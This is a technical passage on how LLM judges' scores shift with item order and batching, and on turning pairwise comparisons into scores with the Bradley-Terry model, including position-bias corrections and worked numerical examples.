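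Voting over batches with different members also averages out the effect of which items are judged together. Yet the majority of fifteen random batches still disagreed with the single-item decision on 8.4–17.8% of items, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch. Being judged alongside other items therefore shifts some verdicts in a consistent direction, and voting does not remove that shift, just as averaging did not correct the compressed scores in the three-item example. A general change in strictness explains only part of the disagreement. With the threshold adjusted so that batches passed as many items as single-item prompts did, the two methods still disagreed on 7.9–13.5% of items.

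### Attention masks that hide the order

Another approach changes how the model processes the prompt. Language models use attention, which lets each token draw information from earlier tokens. A mask determines which tokens it can draw on, and a position number marks each token's place in the text. Both normally give the model information about the order of a list.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both the attention mask and the position numbers. Their mask lets a token in one item draw on the instructions and its own item, but not on the other items. Position numbers restart at the same value for each item, so no item comes first. Any text after the items can draw on all of them. Attention sums the contributions of these tokens, and a sum is the same in any order, so the researchers could prove that reordering the items can't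 change the output.

*Set-LLM* (2025) points out that changing the position numbers isn't enough. If the facts "Ann is tall" and "Bob is short" are both numbered from 1, swapping "tall" and "short" leaves the same words at the same positions. Only a mask that keeps each fact separate lets the model match each adjective to the right person.

Hiding the order of items from a model can reduce its accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared their order-hiding method with ordinary prompts on multiple-choice questions, using the answer options as the items. On one test set, accuracy stayed within the range produced by two ordinary orders for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. On another, where they tested all 24 orders, the Llama 2 models did about as well with the method as in a typical order, but Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order. One likely reason is that the models had never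 seen inputs with the order hidden in training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) trains models on such inputs.

Even when the input has no order, an essay's score can still depend on which other essays are in the group. If the teacher puts ten essays through this mask, the model answers after all ten and can draw on any of them. It also writes the scores one after another, and each can depend on those before it. Finally, the model needs labels to show which score belongs to which essay, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that numbering the items brings an order back in.

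Separability takes a stricter mask, under which each score draws only on the shared instructions and its own item. The item's label and position numbers must not depend on its slot either. If s is the shared text and x_t the text of the item in slot t, the probability of the whole list of scores becomes

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_k \mid s, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(y_t \mid s, x_t),$$

with no neighbours' texts and no earlier scores in any factor.

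Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, built a recommender of this kind. It scores 25 films or books for a user in a single pass, and each item's score depends only on the user's history and the item's own text. They compared it with a model trained in the same way but with ordinary attention. When Llama 3.2 3B ranked films, the share of pairs that changed order between two shuffles was about 5.7% with ordinary attention and 0.6% with the new design. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.849 to 0.817. When Mistral 7B ranked books, the share of changed pairs fell from 13% to 0.8%, and quality fell from 0.462 to 0.417. Bito and colleagues suggest that isolating the items discards useful comparisons between them.

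A separable mask can also work without training. In *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) put many questions about one document into a single prompt and generate all the answers in parallel. Each answer depends only on the document, its own question and the words already generated for that answer, so in exact arithmetic the answers are the same as with separate prompts. In tests on six open-weight models, 91–100% of the answers matched those from separate prompts exactly, and the rest differed because of rounding.

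The method answered up to seven times as many questions per second as ordinary separate prompts. A teacher could use a rubric as the shared document and essays as the questions, though she would probably gain less if the essays were long and the rubric short. She would also need control over the software that runs the model, which she wouldn't have through a company's website or programming interface. The method would take less computing time than separate prompts, but it would still score each essay separately, without a common reference.

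### Training a model to score consistently

Someone with access to a model's weights can instead keep ordinary joint prompts and train the model to give steadier scores. Frohmann and colleagues show the model the same n documents in two different orders and minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left[\bigl(s_1(d)-t(d)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{4}\bigl(s_1(d)-s_2(d)\bigr)^2\right].$$

Here s₁(d) and s₂(d) are document d's scores in the two orders, and t(d) is a target score, by default from the same model before training. The left-hand term keeps the scores close to the targets. The other term, weighted by λ, penalises differences between a document's scores in different orders. With the penalty alone, the model would learn to give consistent scores unrelated to relevance. Training with up to eight orders at a time made no detectable difference to ranking quality.

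| Qwen3-4B | Overlap of passing documents | Answers that changed | Selected response pairs that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf, one order | 0.44 | 22.1% | 87.7% |
| Off the shelf, average of ten orders | 0.71 | 15.7% | 63.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one order | 0.66 | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Consistency training, one order | 0.84 | 12.5% | 66.1% |

The model trained for consistency gave more stable scores with a single order than the original model did when averaged over ten orders, on two of the three measures. Ranking quality did not decline. The training took about 90 GPU-hours but only has to be done once, whereas averaging multiplies the compute needed for every use.

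Training reduces order sensitivity but does not eliminate it. Two shuffles still produced different pairs of preferred and rejected responses about two-thirds of the time. The penalty also acts only on differences between orders, so it does not correct an error that is the same in every order.

### Telling the model to ignore the order

Adding an instruction to the prompt would be the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. Xie and Alanwar stated in the prompt that each answer is graded on its own, and the verdicts still weren't stable. In earlier experiments on Chinese social-media comments, they quoted the target comment again inside the question, which didn't remove the effect either.

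Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore the order of the score levels, but the spread of their position preferences stayed at 0.99 of its original value. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 0.92. Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 about earlier scores, which also worked only partly.

*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey, reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which telling models to "avoid any position biases" made position bias worse. The models chose between two options labelled (A) and (B), and the instruction increased their preference for the second by over five percentage points. With other labels, the same instruction had different effects. The tests involved choices rather than scores, but they are a good reason to test an instruction by shuffling the order before relying on it.

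### Whether single-item scores are more accurate

Single-item scores can also be wrong. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, both formats agreed with human labels about equally well, and when the two formats disagreed, neither was reliably right.

Grading an item alone agrees with the majority of random batches about as often as grading it in one more random batch does. After adjusting for strictness, Xie and Alanwar found that single-item decisions differed from the majority of thirteen random batches on 10.4% of items, while decisions from one more random batch differed from such a majority on 11.0%. Rewording the instructions also changed 3–8% of single-item decisions on the harm and grading tasks.

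The joint prompt is better on some tasks. Frohmann and colleagues found that when a question required evidence from several documents, their trained model ranked documents better if it scored ten together instead of one at a time. The improvement was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found no clear difference when the task was to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search.

The reason to use single-item prompts is therefore consistency. If the model is too strict, the teacher can mark a sample of essays by hand, estimate how much lower the model's marks are, and correct the rest. The same correction works on average with a joint prompt, but each essay's error still depends on the list it was in. With separate prompts and no randomness in the model's answers, identical essays also get the same mark, apart from occasional numerical noise.

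## How pairwise comparisons become scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise comparison needs no common scale, because the model only has to choose the better of two essays. It outputs no scores, so no earlier score can anchor a later one. Each essay also shares its prompt with only one other essay, instead of nine or twenty-four.

Comparison also avoids the bunching that occurs with direct scores. When *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* had Llama-3.3-70B rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, most of them got a 1 or an 8. When the model chooses between two advertisements, it doesn't have to pick a number. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), a proposal for finding the conference papers that most need another reviewer, argues that comparisons also depend less on how strict a model is, which would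 make them more robust to a change of model. Order can still matter, though, because one of the two items has to come first in the prompt.

### The formula

To turn the choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a positive strength s_i. The probability that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

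Here θ_i, the natural logarithm of s_i, is item i's score. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, giving 0.5 at zero and approaching 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The odds that i beats j are s_i to s_j, so θ_i − θ_j is the logarithm of those odds.

Suppose a model judges three essays, A, B and C, comparing each pair 20 times. A beats B in 15 trials, B beats C in 15, and A beats C in 18. Strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, since 9/(9+3) and 3/(3+1) are both 75% and 9/(9+1) is 90%. With C's score set to zero, B's is ln 3 = 1.10 and A's is ln 9 = 2.20.

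The fit is exact because the odds multiply. A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, so A has to beat C at 9 to 1. If A had beaten C in only 10 of 20 trials, the odds would have been even, and no set of strengths could match all three results. The best the Bradley-Terry model can do is a compromise, with strengths of about 2.0, 1.4 and 1:

| Pair | Wins in the first case | Predicted | Wins in the second case | Predicted |
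|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 11.7 |
| B over C | 15 | 15 | 15 | 11.7 |
| A over C | 18 | 18 | 10 | 13.3 |

Every prediction in the second case is off by more than three wins. By a standard likelihood-ratio test, a misfit this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the Bradley-Terry model were true. But the software would still return three scores, so anyone who uses them should compare the predicted wins with the observed ones.

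### Finding the best scores

Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j, n_ij the number of times the two met, and W_i the total number of wins for i. If the trials are independent, the probability of the whole set of results is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

$$\ell = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\left[\ln s_i - \ln(s_i + s_j)\right].$$

The best-fitting strengths are those that make ℓ as large as possible. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each s_i is zero:

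$$\frac{W_i}{s_i} - \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{n_{ij}}{s_i + s_j} = 0.$$

Multiplying by s_i shows what this condition means. The number of times an item won must equal the number of wins that the formula predicts for it. Solving for the s_i in the first term gives an update that one can repeat until the strengths stop changing:

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(s_i + s_j)}.$$

In the first case above, A has 33 wins, B has 20 and C has 7. If every strength starts at 1, the update for A gives 33/(20/2 + 20/2) = 1.65. With that new value, B becomes 1.14, and C then becomes 0.41. The strengths are now in the ratio 4.0 : 2.8 : 1. A second round gives 6.2 : 3.3 : 1, and later rounds approach 9 : 3 : 1.

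Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the update never makes the fit worse. The term −ln(s_i + s_j) makes ℓ hard to maximise because it links the two strengths. Hunter replaces each such term with a straight line that touches it at the current strengths and never lies above it. The resulting function can be maximised for one strength at a time, and its maximum is the update above. This function equals ℓ at the current strengths and never exceeds it, so any step that raises the function raises ℓ by at least as much.

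The update dates from 1929, when Ernst Zermelo introduced the model, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. It can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j/(s_i+s_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(s_i+s_j)}.$$

On the three essays, the faster version gives strengths in the ratio 7.1 : 3.4 : 1 after one round and 9.3 : 3.0 : 1 after two. In Newman's simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it needed 12 rounds on average, while Zermelo's version needed 1,270. However, the strengths have to be updated one at a time. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) proves that the faster version may never settle if they all change at once.

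If every pair meets equally often, counting wins gives the same ranking as the Bradley-Terry fit. Counting becomes unfair when items face different opponents. Suppose essay D meets only A and wins 10 of 20, while essay E meets only C and wins 15 of 20. E has the better record, but it faced the weakest essay while D faced the strongest. The fit takes this into account and gives D a strength of 9 and E a strength of 3. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which uses comparisons to select among a model's attempts at a problem, uses the fit rather than win rates because it compares each attempt with only four others chosen at random.

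### What the fit needs

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero falls on the scale. The analyst has to choose, usually by setting one item's score or the average score to zero. If the average is zero, an item's strength equals its odds of beating an item with the average score.

The comparisons must also connect the items. If a teacher compares essays only within each of two classes, the scores from one class cannot be compared with those from the other. Adding some comparisons between the classes does not guarantee finite scores. If every essay from one class beats every essay it is compared with from the other, widening the gap between the two classes' scores always improves the fit, so the gap grows without limit. Finite scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least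 one win over the other.

*Resorting Media Ratings*, which describes a program for re-ranking one's own ratings, gives an example of the problem. The program starts with 23 anime titles and the user's old ratings, which it converts into a few initial comparisons. After three more comparisons, the titles fall into three groups, and every win between groups goes to the title in the higher group. The program puts the groups' scores at around 20, 0 and −20, with standard errors of about 18,000 for the top and bottom groups. The scores for those two groups diverge to plus and minus infinity during fitting, so 20 and −20 are only the values at which the software stopped.

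A prior, an assumption about the scores before any comparisons, prevents this. Newman adds two imaginary games for each item against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Suppose A and B are the only items and A beats B in all 20 trials. The gap between their scores is infinite without the prior and 3.3 with it. If A wins 200 out of 200, the gap with the prior is 5.4.

This is a particular problem with language models because a model with sampling randomness turned off will almost always repeat its choice. The extra 180 trials therefore add practically no information about the essays, but they still widen the gap from 3.3 to 5.4.

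If the software provides the model's probabilities, an evaluator can instead ask once and record how likely the model was to choose each item. A probability of 0.75 then counts as three-quarters of a win for one item and a quarter of a win for the other. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fits the Bradley-Terry model to such probabilities after averaging them over the two orders of each pair.

### Ties, Elo and Thurstone's model

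The basic formula doesn't allow for ties. The simplest solution is to count a tie as half a win for each item. Two older extensions give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper's assumes that a judge declares a tie when it perceives a difference smaller than some threshold, while Davidson's makes the probability of a tie proportional to √(s_i s_j). Each uses one number to set how common ties are. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that one number wasn't enough to model votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The predicted ties were off by more than 10%, and letting the tie rate vary between pairs greatly reduced the error.

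Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula on a different scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, essay A would be about 382 points above essay C. Elo ratings are usually calculated differently, with an update after each game. The winner gains k(1 − p) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where p is the winner's probability of winning, based on the ratings before the game, and k is a constant, often 32.

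The result therefore depends on the order of the games. If players A and B start with equal ratings, A finishes 1.5 points below its starting rating after a win and then a loss, but 1.5 points above it after a loss and then a win. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ranking Unraveled* that the Bradley-Terry fit avoids this by using all the results at once. That makes it a better choice for anyone using comparisons to avoid order effects.

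Thurstone's model, from 1927, assumes that a judge's impression of each item varies from one look to the next around an average μ_i. The item with the better impression wins. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and v_ij is the variance of the difference between the two impressions. With equal variances, this model behaves almost exactly like Bradley-Terry. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time instead of 90%, which 20 trials could never distinguish.

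### How uncertain the scores are

The bootstrap is a common way to put intervals around the scores. The analyst draws a new set of comparisons at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and refits the scores, perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of an item's refitted scores form its interval.

Intervals can be wide even when the fit is perfect. In the first case above, A's strength relative to C is 9, but even after 60 trials on three essays, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 25. Ranks need separate treatment, because a slight change in an item's score can make its rank jump. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends the multiplier bootstrap, a variant that gives the comparisons random weights instead of redrawing them.

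A bootstrap can reveal only variation that is in the data. If the model always favours the first essay and the teacher always puts A first, every resample will contain the same bias, and the interval will be narrow but around the wrong value. Daynauth and colleagues make a related point about Chatbot Arena: a narrow interval for a chatbot doesn't guarantee how it will do against chatbots it hasn't been compared with.

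### The cost of comparing pairs

Twenty items make 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders takes 380 prompts, compared with 20 single-item prompts or one joint prompt. With the teacher's 2,000-token instructions, 200-token essays and cached tokens at a tenth of the price, the input costs are:

| Method for 20 essays | Prompts | Input cost, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
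| One joint prompt | 1 | 4,200 |
| One essay per prompt | 20 | 8,000 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 380 | 228,000 |

Comparison takes more than 28 times as much computation as separate scoring here, and the gap widens as the list grows. Repeating each comparison 20 times, as in the example with A, B and C, would multiply the computation by 20.

For long lists, most pairs are unnecessary. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, had models compare 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. Each article had 240 possible comparisons, counting both orders. The table gives the correlation with human rankings for FlanT5-3B, a small open-weight model.

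| Scoring method | 48 comparisons | All 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Bradley-Terry, from choices | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Bradley-Terry, from probabilities | 0.43 | 0.44 |

When every comparison was available, the choice of method made little difference to accuracy. With only a fifth of the comparisons, using probabilities kept nearly all of the accuracy, while counting wins lost almost a quarter of it. In a set of 1,056 stories, the scores mostly settled once there were about ten times as many comparisons as stories, or roughly 2% of all pairs. The same ratio would mean 200 comparisons for 20 essays, which form only 190 pairs, so comparing a subset of pairs saves little on short lists. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing a sparse set of pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model when placing hundreds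 of exam questions on one scale.

An adaptive method uses the results so far to choose the next pair. A comparison is most informative when its outcome is hard to predict and the gap between the two scores is still uncertain. Liusie and colleagues derive a rule that picks the pair with the largest value of

$$p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij}) \times \operatorname{Var}(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where p_ij is the current estimate of the probability that i wins. The first factor is largest at 50% and close to zero when one item is almost certain to win. The rule requires a new fit after every comparison, so they also tested a cheaper version that leaves out the first factor and can choose all the pairs in advance. With 48 comparisons per article, it raised the correlations by only about 0.005 over random pairs when the scores came from probabilities.

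Adaptive choice may help more in other settings. In simulations, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) got the most accurate rankings at low to moderate noise from a rule that chooses pairs using the entropy of their outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Mercer's *pairwiseLLM* (2026), a software package that uses language models to compare student writing, also chooses pairs adaptively, and can estimate how often the model answers at random and how strongly it favours one position. A drawback of adaptive choice, as Fang and colleagues note, is that the standard theory of how accurate the scores are assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the items' strengths.

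### What the model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model places every item on a single scale. For 20 essays, it has to reproduce 190 win probabilities with only 19 free parameters. This works if the judge compares every pair on the same overall quality. It can fail if one pair draws the judge's attention to the argument and another to the grammar, as might have happened in the second case above. The model also can't represent circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

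The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that trials are independent. Twenty runs of an identical prompt can show how random the language model's choice is, but they all share the same wording and essay order, so they are much weaker evidence than the choices of 20 separate judges would be.

Finally, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds between two items don't depend on which other items are in the study. Each prompt contains only two essays, but the scores are fitted to all the comparisons together. If A beats B in 15 of 20 trials and there are no other essays, the gap between their scores is 1.10. If a third essay, C, is added and the results between A and B stay the same, the gap can remain at 1.10 or fall to 0.34, depending on how C does against each of them. The choice of essays can therefore affect pairwise scores too, through the calculation instead of the prompt.

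*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, prevents this by comparing each new system only with a fixed set of reference systems. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to one new system's comparisons at a time, along with the stored results among the references, so adding or removing other new systems can't change its score. The teacher could do the same with a fixed set of reference essays, and the number of comparisons would grow only in proportion to the number of new essays.

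### What the scores mean

A gap of 1.10 between two scores means that the model chooses the higher-scoring item at odds of 3 to 1. It doesn't mean that the item is 1.10 units better, or three times as good. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of zero doesn't mean that an item has no quality, and the ratio of two scores has no meaning.

The size of a gap also reflects how consistently the model chooses. Suppose the difference in quality between A and B is the same for two models, but one picks A 75% of the time and the other, which is less erratic, picks A 95% of the time. The gap is 1.10 for the first and 2.94 for the second. In Thurstone's formula, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference in quality divided by the noise, so doubling both leaves every probability the same. Ameli and colleagues discuss this ambiguity, which no number of comparisons can resolve.

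Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words, can have the same effect. When the model answers with its choice immediately, sampling divides the log-odds of that choice by the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns a 75% preference into a 90% one and doubles every gap between scores, even with the same essays and model. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps aren't comparable between models, or even between two runs of one model at different temperatures.

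Converting the scores into dollars, hours or moral weights therefore requires an assumption that can't be derived from the comparisons. Suppose A, B and C are tasks instead of essays, the model has judged which of each pair takes longer, and the results are again 15, 15 and 18 out of 20. B's score is halfway between the other two. If C is known to take one hour and A sixteen, B takes 8.5 hours if the scores rise in proportion to time, but four hours if they rise in proportion to its logarithm. Both answers fit the model's choices equally well. More tasks with known times could help decide between them. Asking the model how many times longer one task takes than another could also help, but that means asking it for a number again.

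## Order effects within pairwise comparisons

If the teacher asks the model which of two essays is better, then swaps their order and asks again, the model may choose whichever essay comes first both times, and so pick a different winner.

@LechMazur (2026) built the LLM Position Bias Benchmark to measure how often models change their choice when the order of two texts is reversed. Models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compare them again in the opposite order. At the launch in April 2026, the median model changed its choice in 45% of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. The two stories are nearly identical, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be for essays that clearly differ in quality.

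Some models strongly favour whichever item comes second. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated position effects for three models that compared summaries, where negative numbers indicate a preference for the second slot. The effect was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 order-dependent verdicts, 794 consistently favoured the second slot and one favoured the first.

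### Robust and fragile preferences

The direction of the order effect can also depend on how good the options are. *Fragile Preferences* tested three small and now old models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) on pairs of résumés and pairs of paint colours in four tiers of quality. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but the point at which they switched varied. With résumés, Llama 3 8B favoured the first option in the top two tiers, while GPT-4o-mini did so only in the top one.

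A model that always picks the first slot may just be breaking a tie, which does little harm. It may also have a real preference that the order overrides. To tell these apart, the researchers showed each pair in both orders equally often and compared the model's choices at two temperatures:

| Type of preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | That option more than half the time |
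| Fragile | Same slot in both orders | One option more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Same slot in both orders | Each option half the time |

With colours, every model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time at temperature 0, in every tier. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and tier showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, so the temperature 0 results in those cases only look like indifference. In those eight cases, a model at temperature 0 would pick the less preferred colour whenever that colour was in the favoured slot.

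The option is worse only by the model's own standard, since nobody can say which paint colour is better. The researchers also selected pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so the experiment shows that fragile preferences exist but doesn't measure how common they are. It also shows that repeating a question at temperature 0 can't uncover them, because each colour wins once when the question is asked in both orders, and the two are still tied after a hundred repeats.

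### Adding a position term

The usual repair is to show each pair in both orders and add a position term, δ, to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \begin{cases} \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j + \delta) & \text{when } i \text{ comes first,} \\ \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j - \delta) & \text{when } i \text{ comes second.} \end{cases}$$

A positive δ favours the first slot. *DIAL* (2026) traces the idea to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver.

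Many evaluators skip the extra term and simply average an item's win rates over the two orders, a practice that some critics dispute when the aim is to measure a model's values. Suppose essay i's true score is 1 higher than essay j's. The table shows what happens to that gap:

| δ | i's win rate when first | i's win rate when second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.00 |
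| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.720 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.45 |

Averaging the two orders still identifies the better essay, but it shrinks the measured gap, by more than half when the bias is strong. The bottom row also shows a fragile preference. The bias of 2 is larger than the gap of 1 between the essays, so at temperature 0 the model would choose the first slot in both orders and the average would be exactly 0.5.

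Averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so multiplying every score by a constant can't undo it. With δ = 2, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.45, a gap of 2 becomes 1.05 and a gap of 3 becomes 1.83. The widest gap is three times the narrowest, but after averaging it looks about four times as wide. This matters to someone who plans to convert the scores into hours or dollars, but not to someone who needs only the ranking.

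If the software provides the model's probabilities, the shrinkage is easy to avoid by averaging the log-odds instead of the win rates, as *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) does. In the bottom row of the table, the log-odds that i wins are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. Their average is 1, the true gap, and half their difference is 2, the position bias. Gondara and colleagues used the same arithmetic to separate bias from preference. It works even if the bias varies from pair to pair, provided each pair's bias is equally strong in both orders.

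When probabilities aren't available, the analyst can estimate δ together with the scores, using the method from the previous section. The data must record which item came first in each comparison. Randomizing the order of each comparison lets the analyst separate the effect of position from that of quality, so it isn't necessary to show every pair in both orders.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* used random orders, with 40 comparisons per item. The share of comparisons in which an item came first had a standard deviation of only 0.08 around one half. The researchers calculate that changing the position coefficient therefore has little effect on any item's score, and that the effect falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. Their calculation concerns small changes to a term already in the model. Leaving a large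 position bias out of the model can still be harmful, since the shrinkage in the table occurs even when the orders balance perfectly.

Extra terms can make a ranking model less accurate when there is no bias to correct. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated an unbiased judge and tried to recover the top items from its choices. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model recovered 86% of them, while a version with terms for position and for features such as length recovered 79%.

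Position bias is also easier to correct than most other biases, because an evaluator can swap two essays without changing either of them. Length can't be varied without changing the essay, so if a model tends to choose longer essays, its choices alone can't show whether those essays are better or the model is biased toward length. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends terms for position, length and a judge's preference for its own answers, but only the position term can be tested with an experiment as simple as swapping the order.

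### What position bias does to a panel of judges

Leaving out the position term can be more harmful when several models act as judges. A common extension of Bradley-Terry gives each judge k a sensitivity, γ_k, and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(γ_k(θ_i − θ_j)). A judge with high sensitivity responds strongly to differences in quality and has more influence on the final ranking. Evaluators may drop judges with low sensitivity as unreliable.

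Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that this model mistakes position bias for low sensitivity. If both orders occur equally often and the items are close in quality, leaving out position multiplies a judge's fitted sensitivity by about

$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(\delta/2).$$

D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity is 36% of the true value. When δ is 2, the formula gives 42%, close to the 45% in the table above.

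Liu and colleagues tested the formula on one of four public datasets with 65,208 judgments in total. They estimated each judge's position bias on some questions and its sensitivity on others. Fifteen of the 18 judges gave usable ratios, and adding the position term raised the sensitivity of 14 of them. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The changes followed the formula closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale.

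Averaging the two orders wasn't enough for the most biased judges. With averaging, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was 54% of its sensitivity with a position term. The median across the 15 judges was 93%, so most judges lost little sensitivity.

The position term also can't help when a judge's choices hardly depend on quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the answer shown first in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs, so its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

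Across the four datasets, the position term reduced the error in predicting unseen judgments by 14–23%, as measured by log loss. On three of the datasets, it changed which three judges were least sensitive. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, adding the term changed the top-ranked chatbot from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human voters also ranked first. One judge's shrinkage wouldn't reverse a ranking, but a panel's ranking can change when some judges gain influence and others lose it.

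The leaderboard result is weaker evidence than the gain in prediction, because only two adjacent chatbots out of six swapped places. When Liu and colleagues used the scores to predict individual human votes, the position term reduced log loss only from 0.569 to 0.560.

### When one position term isn't enough

A single δ assumes that position shifts the score difference by the same amount for every pair. It still predicts the common finding, reported by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *Judging the Judges*, that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers. At temperature 0, a bias of 0.5 reverses the model's choice for every pair whose scores differ by less than 0.5 and for no others.

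A single constant term can't capture the pattern in *Fragile Preferences*, where models favour the first slot for good options and the second for poor ones. If δ is 2 for pairs of good essays and −2 for pairs of poor ones, the single fitted value could be near zero, and the scores would shrink almost as much as they would without the term. Estimating δ separately for each quality tier would help, as would averaging log-odds pair by pair.

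Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimated separate error rates for when the better text comes first and when it comes second. Six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared 100 texts of each of five kinds. Li had no correct answers to check against, so the estimates were based on how far the texts' win counts under each model departed from those of a perfectly consistent ranking. The error rates were mostly below 20% for slogans, poems and academic abstracts, and between 20% and 50% for paragraphs of random or invented words. The two rates were usually similar. For GPT-4.1 mini on poems, they were 15.5% with the better poem first and 10% with it second.

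Li's figures for the poems don't quite fit the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely in every pair. If the error rate is 13%, Li's estimate using a single rate, the two orders should disagree in 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of pairs. Using the two separate rates gives almost the same prediction, but the orders disagreed in 39% of pairs. Perhaps the disagreements are concentrated among poems of similar quality, where they have little effect on the win counts. If so, the low error rates describe the overall ranking better than they describe comparisons between similar poems.

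Li also reports that a Bradley-Terry model with a bias term gave less coherent estimates of error. But Li chose the size of that term by minimizing or maximizing the spread of the scores, instead of fitting it to the choices made in each order, so we can infer little from this result about position terms fitted in the usual way.

Showing the model how to behave isn't a reliable substitute. Zeng and colleagues added to the prompt a worked example in which the same passage wins in both orders. The example almost eliminated Llama-3-70B's strong preference for the passage in the second slot, but it made GPT-4, which had been nearly neutral, strongly favour the first.

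### Cycles

A position term also can't repair a cycle, the kind of circular preference that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce.

Position bias can make a model's preferences look cyclic. Suppose a model always chooses the first slot, and the teacher shows A before B, B before C and C before A. The results form a cycle, although the model has no preference among the three. Showing each pair in both orders would produce three ties instead.

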